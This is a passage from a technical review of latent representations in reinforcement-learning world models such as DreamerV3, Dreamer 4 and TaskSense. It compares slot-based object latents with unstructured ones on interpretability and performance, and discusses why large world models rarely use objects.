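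Results for DreamerV3 itself are mixed. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple control tasks, with four seeds each. They measured each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers. In most conditions, this was at most 7% for positions but 3% to 22% for velocities, so the models encode positions better than velocities.

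They also checked whether the model's own predictions stay accurate. After $H$ steps without new images, they compared the predicted latent $\hat z_H$ with the latent $z_H$ that the encoder extracts from the real images:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

On a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, DreamerV3 scored 64% after 10 steps when it learned from images and 95% when it learned from the true state. Yet agents could solve tasks even when their predictions were very inaccurate. A probe may miss such errors. In a simulation where the latent was the exact state but the dynamics were noisy, the probe was always perfect while the reward fell. A readable latent, with or without slots, therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

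*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people can understand and change DreamerV3. It identifies small subnetworks that store and use the agent's memory. As little as 0.16% of the parameters was enough to keep full task performance, which would be about 19,000 parameters in a 12-million-parameter model. Editing these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average. The edits show that the subnetworks affect decisions, whereas the attention maps don't show whether slots do. But a list of 19,000 parameters is still harder to read than an image of a slot covering a cube.

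Other researchers train latents to be easier to read without dividing them into objects. *LpWM* (2026) trains a latent in which most entries are exactly zero. In a test environment with several regimes of motion, the set of nonzero entries identified the current regime with 94–99% accuracy. With an added term that encourages this set to change slowly, these entries also tracked contact in a cube-moving task. Sparsity also helped control on PushT, where planning with a small predictor worked with the sparse latent but failed with a dense one.

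*DSReg* (2026) tries to give each physical variable its own entry in the latent state, without reconstructing images. The method can't determine the order or sign of the entries, so a person still has to work out which one is the cart's position, for example. When the entries do match physical variables, each depends on only a few others, and a very simple model can predict them from 64 recorded transitions. The same model fails when the entries mix the variables, because each entry then depends on all the others.

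These methods weaken the case for accepting a lower score to get slots, at least in simple scenes. None of the probing studies covers a scene with several similar objects and a relational goal, which is where slots have helped most. Probes also require true positions or other labels, which are easy to get from a simulator but not from a real kitchen. A person can often check a slot without labels by looking at its mask.

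### Must interpretable models perform worse?

The question of whether accuracy and interpretability conflict is older than world models. Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, wrote in 2001 that they do in prediction. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected this as a general rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

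Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a person's age and number of past offences. Her main example is a short list of rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. More generally, she argues that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be interpretable.

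*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* argues that the best interpretable model can at most match the best model overall. Rudin's examples show that the two can perform equally well, but researchers have to measure whether they do on a new problem. Even where a good interpretable model exists, finding it may take far more computing time.

A slot encoder is meant to turn pixels, which are not meaningful inputs in Rudin's sense, into inputs that are. This step can fail in many ways, as when SOLD's frozen encoder lost the lifted cube. The results fit her view better where encoders separated the objects well. SLATE and the CNN tied on Object Goal, and slots did clearly better on the comparison tasks. These results don't contradict the reply, which concerns the best possible model, because the CNN agent was probably far from that. The experiments therefore don't support a general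 trade-off, though they don't rule out that slots reduce performance on particular tasks such as pushing a cube.

Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model after the fact, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. SOLD and STICA pass readable slots to an opaque transformer, and their attention maps are explanations after the fact. By her standard, these agents have an interpretable input but not an interpretable policy.

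Researchers also probably don't accept lower scores for the sake of interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues mention interpretability as a benefit of slots, but they expect slots to make learning more efficient too, and their main evidence is success rates.

### Latents in large world models

Dreamer 4 is the best-documented large successor to DreamerV3. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It has 2 billion parameters and no object latents. Its encoder works as follows:

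1. It cuts each frame into patches and hides a random share of them, up to 90%, during training.
2. A transformer passes information from the patches to a set of learned latent tokens.
3. A small bottleneck compresses these tokens, and a decoder redraws the frame from them.

A second transformer then predicts the compressed frame as 256 continuous vectors, or 512 for real-world video. Like slots, each latent token collects information from the image through attention. But the tokens don't compete for parts of the image, so nothing pushes each one to represent a separate object.

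Hafner and colleagues explain the design by saying that the model needs the capacity to predict complicated interactions but must still run at 20 frames per second on one graphics processor, so that a person can play inside it. Going from 64 to 256 vectors improved FVD, a measure of video quality, from 91 to 57 but reduced the speed from 28.9 to 21.4 frames per second. The paper's main text doesn't discuss object-centric latents, so it gives no reason for rejecting them.

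Dreamer 4, a large world model without slots, learned enough about objects for human players to complete 14 of 16 tasks inside its simulation of Minecraft, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. A policy trained in Dreamer 4's simulation, without any practice in the real game, found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games. The model still tracks the inventory poorly, and its memory covers less than ten seconds.

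Other recent lines of work also do without slots, as far as their descriptions show:

- Hafner and colleagues group Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating playable scenes, with controllable video models based on scalable architectures such as diffusion transformers. This says little about Genie 3's latent or why its developers chose it.
- Kim classifies V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 as models that predict embeddings of video instead of pixels. The purpose of such latents is to keep what helps prediction and drop irrelevant detail, which doesn't require a division into objects. Causal-JEPA shows that the same general approach can work with slots.
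- NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, two smaller variants from 2026, change how images train the latent but keep Dreamer's recurrent format, according to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026).

### TaskSense, attention without objects

Unstructured agents can also learn to ignore irrelevant parts of an image, which is one of the main benefits expected from slots. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) adds a filter to DreamerV3 that darkens parts of each image before it reaches the encoder.

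The filter divides a 64 by 64 image into an 8 by 8 grid. A small network takes the agent's previous latent state and gives each cell a probability of being relevant. During training, the filter draws random weights from these probabilities and multiplies the pixels by them. The decoder has to redraw only the filtered image, so the latent doesn't need to store the background. Two additional losses shape the filter:

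$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$$

The first two terms are DreamerV3's dynamics loss and the loss for reconstructing the filtered image. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ is the average probability over all cells, which pushes the filter to keep as little as possible. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ penalizes errors in predicting the agent's action from the change between two encoded images, which pushes the filter to keep whatever moves when the agent acts.

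The table gives the average return over five seeds on six tasks, rounded to whole numbers, first with plain backgrounds and then with a random photograph behind the robot at every step.

| Task | Plain, DreamerV3 | Plain, TaskSense | Photographs, DreamerV3 | Photographs, TaskSense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Run | 724 | 474 | 286 | 531 |
| Walker Walk | 963 | 959 | 738 | 894 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 966 | 972 |
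| Cheetah Run | 885 | 755 | 267 | 402 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 865 | 125 | 140 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 221 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 777 | 708 | 397 | 490 |

With photographs as backgrounds, TaskSense scores higher than DreamerV3 on every task, but almost all of its lead comes from Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Walker Run. Both agents fail at Hopper Hop and do badly at Cartpole Swingup. With plain backgrounds, TaskSense's mean score is 69 points lower than DreamerV3's, and its return on Walker Run is about a third lower, although Islam and Huber write that it matches DreamerV3. The filter therefore lowers performance when there is nothing to filter out.

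TaskSense also produces an attention map, which on Cheetah Run highlights the legs but not the torso or the background. Because the filter acts before the encoder, the map shows how strongly each part of the image reaches the model, whereas SOLD's map shows mixing inside the policy. But the filter often weakens a region without removing it, so the model may still use pixels that look dark on the map. The map also doesn't separate one leg from the other, and a grid cell can contain parts of two objects.

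These tests included no slot agent, and all six tasks involve a single body, where slots should help least. TaskSense is therefore a substitute for slots for handling distracting backgrounds, but its results don't show that it could identify the object that differs from the others. Dreamer-CDP addresses a related problem by predicting compact internal representations instead of pixels. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) explains that reconstructing images can make an agent focus on detail that is irrelevant to the task.

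### Why large models rarely use objects

No known survey covers why developers of large world models don't use object latents, and the Dreamer 4 paper gives no reason. Any ranking of the possible reasons is therefore an inference from the experiments and from remarks by people who build slot agents.

The best-supported explanation is that finding objects in real scenes is unreliable. Mosbach and colleagues call scaling their slot encoder to complex real-world data "a significant challenge" and write that slot methods often fail in visually complex scenes, although newer ones use large pretrained encoders to reduce the problem. In Minecraft, better segmentation wouldn't be enough, because it isn't clear what should count as an object in a landscape made of thousands of blocks. SOLD used 2 to 10 slots, while Dreamer 4 needed 256 vectors to reach its best video quality.

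The extra engineering probably also slows adoption. Nishimoto and Matsubara write that object-centric agents are less developed because they need additional resources, such as random exploration, labels or pretraining. They had a reason to stress this, since their own agent, STICA, needs none of the three. But the designer still has to choose the number of slots and build a policy network that can handle them, while DreamerV3 uses one configuration for all its tasks. Latent size is a weaker objection, since a scene usually takes fewer vectors to represent with slots than with image patches.

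Lower scores on simple tasks could discourage developers from using slots if they want one agent for everything. SOLD, for example, has a low return on Cartpole-Balance and loses to DreamerV3 on cube pushing. Such scores can't fully explain the limited adoption of slots, because slots do much better on some relational tasks, and SOLD's low scores may not be due to its slots. Dreamer 4's developers also couldn't have compared their Minecraft score with a published slot score, because there isn't one for that task.

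Large datasets may also reduce the need for built-in structure. Dreamer 4 learned most of what it needed from video without recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it achieved 85% of the gain in pixel accuracy that it got from having actions for all of them. It also applied what it had learned about actions to parts of the game for which it had no action data. Slots are meant to allow this kind of reuse from little data, so a developer with thousands of hours of video has less to gain from them. It is unknown whether slots would still help at that scale. *CausalDreamer* (2026) keeps an existing world model's data and planner and changes only the latent that the model predicts. Replacing Dreamer 4's latent with slots in the same way would show their effect directly.
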